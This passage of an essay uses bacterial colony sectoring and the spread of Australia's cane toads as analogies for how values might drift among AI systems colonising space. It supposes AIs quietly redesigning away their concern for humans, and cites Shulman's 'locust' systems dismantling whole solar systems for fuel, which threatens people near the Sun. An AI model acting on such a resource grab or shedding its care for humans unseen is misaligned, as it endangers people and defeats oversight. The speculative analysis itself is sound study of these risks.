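Biologists have watched selection and chance act on populations spreading into empty territory. Oskar Hallatschek and colleagues (2007) mixed two strains of *E. coli* that differed only in the colour of a fluorescent protein, so neither had an advantage. They put a drop of the mixture on nutrient jelly and let the colony grow. The middle stayed mixed, but the rim soon split into single-coloured sectors, each descended from a few cells that happened to be at the edge. Baker's yeast also formed sectors, which were narrower and more numerous.

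This happens because only cells at the rim have fresh food and room to grow. A colony may contain many millions of cells, but a small number at the edge produce nearly all of the next generation. The effective population size (*N*) used in the chance test is therefore far smaller at the front than the total number of cells. If AIs spread in a similar way, a harmless difference such as a concern for humans would end up in every AI in some regions of space and in none in others, whatever its share at the start.

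A strain that grows faster than its neighbours widens its sector as it advances, because its cells can move sideways along the rim without falling behind. On a flat front, a strain faster by a fraction *s* gains about √(2*s*) units sideways for each unit forward. With a 1% advantage, that is 14% of the distance travelled. With Shulman's trillionth, it is 1.4 parts in a million, or about 14,000 light-years on a journey of 10 billion. The Locusts would gain a strip along the border narrower than the Milky Way, in a region billions of light-years across.

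Australia's cane toads show how strong selection for speed can be. In 1935 sugar researchers brought about a hundred toads to Queensland to eat beetles. The toads' front advanced by about 10 kilometres a year from the 1940s to the 1960s, and by more than 50 a year by the early 2000s. Phillips, Shine and colleagues (2006) caught and measured toads near Darwin as the front passed through. The first to arrive had longer legs for their size than later arrivals, and toads at the front had longer legs than toads in the old Queensland populations. Some toads tracked by radio covered up to 1.8 kilometres in a night.

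In later work, Phillips and Shine raised the offspring of toads from old and new populations under the same conditions. The offspring of front-line parents still travelled further, so the difference was largely inherited. The front sorts toads by speed because the fastest arrive together and breed with one another. Speed also harms the toads' health. In one survey, about a tenth of the largest toads near the front had severe spinal arthritis.

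All of this took about 70 years, or a few dozen toad generations. The toads' evolution suggests that a concern for humans would quickly vanish from the front if it noticeably slowed colonists. However, the toads could speed up fivefold because they started slowly. A probe at 99% of light speed can gain at most another 1%, and once every lineage is close to the limit, little variation in speed remains for selection to act on.

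### A concern with nothing to do

Far from Earth, an AI that cares about humans has no people to feed and no planet to spare. It gives up nothing and behaves exactly like one that doesn't care, so competition favors neither, however many rounds there are. Whether the concern persists then depends on which lineages launched first, which probes happened to survive, and whether the concern is linked to a trait that affects competitive success. If the fastest probes came from an AI that cared about humans, the concern would spread with them across billions of galaxies.

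The concern would also be easy to lose, just as the bacteria lost abilities they didn't use. Colonists with billions of years to think might redesign themselves many times, and no one could tell from a colony's performance that the concern was gone.

If AIs that care about humans lost the race to distant galaxies, it would make almost no difference to people on Earth. A colony a million light-years away would learn of a threat to them a million years late, and its help would take at least another million years to arrive. Human survival depends on what happens around the Sun, but the race gives some AIs there a new reason to use it up. Shulman expected locust systems left behind the front to dismantle whole solar systems for fuel, even for a 1 in 10 trillion chance of getting a seed back to the front. AIs that care about humans could stop them only if they held the Sun when the race began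 or had enough power there to defend it.
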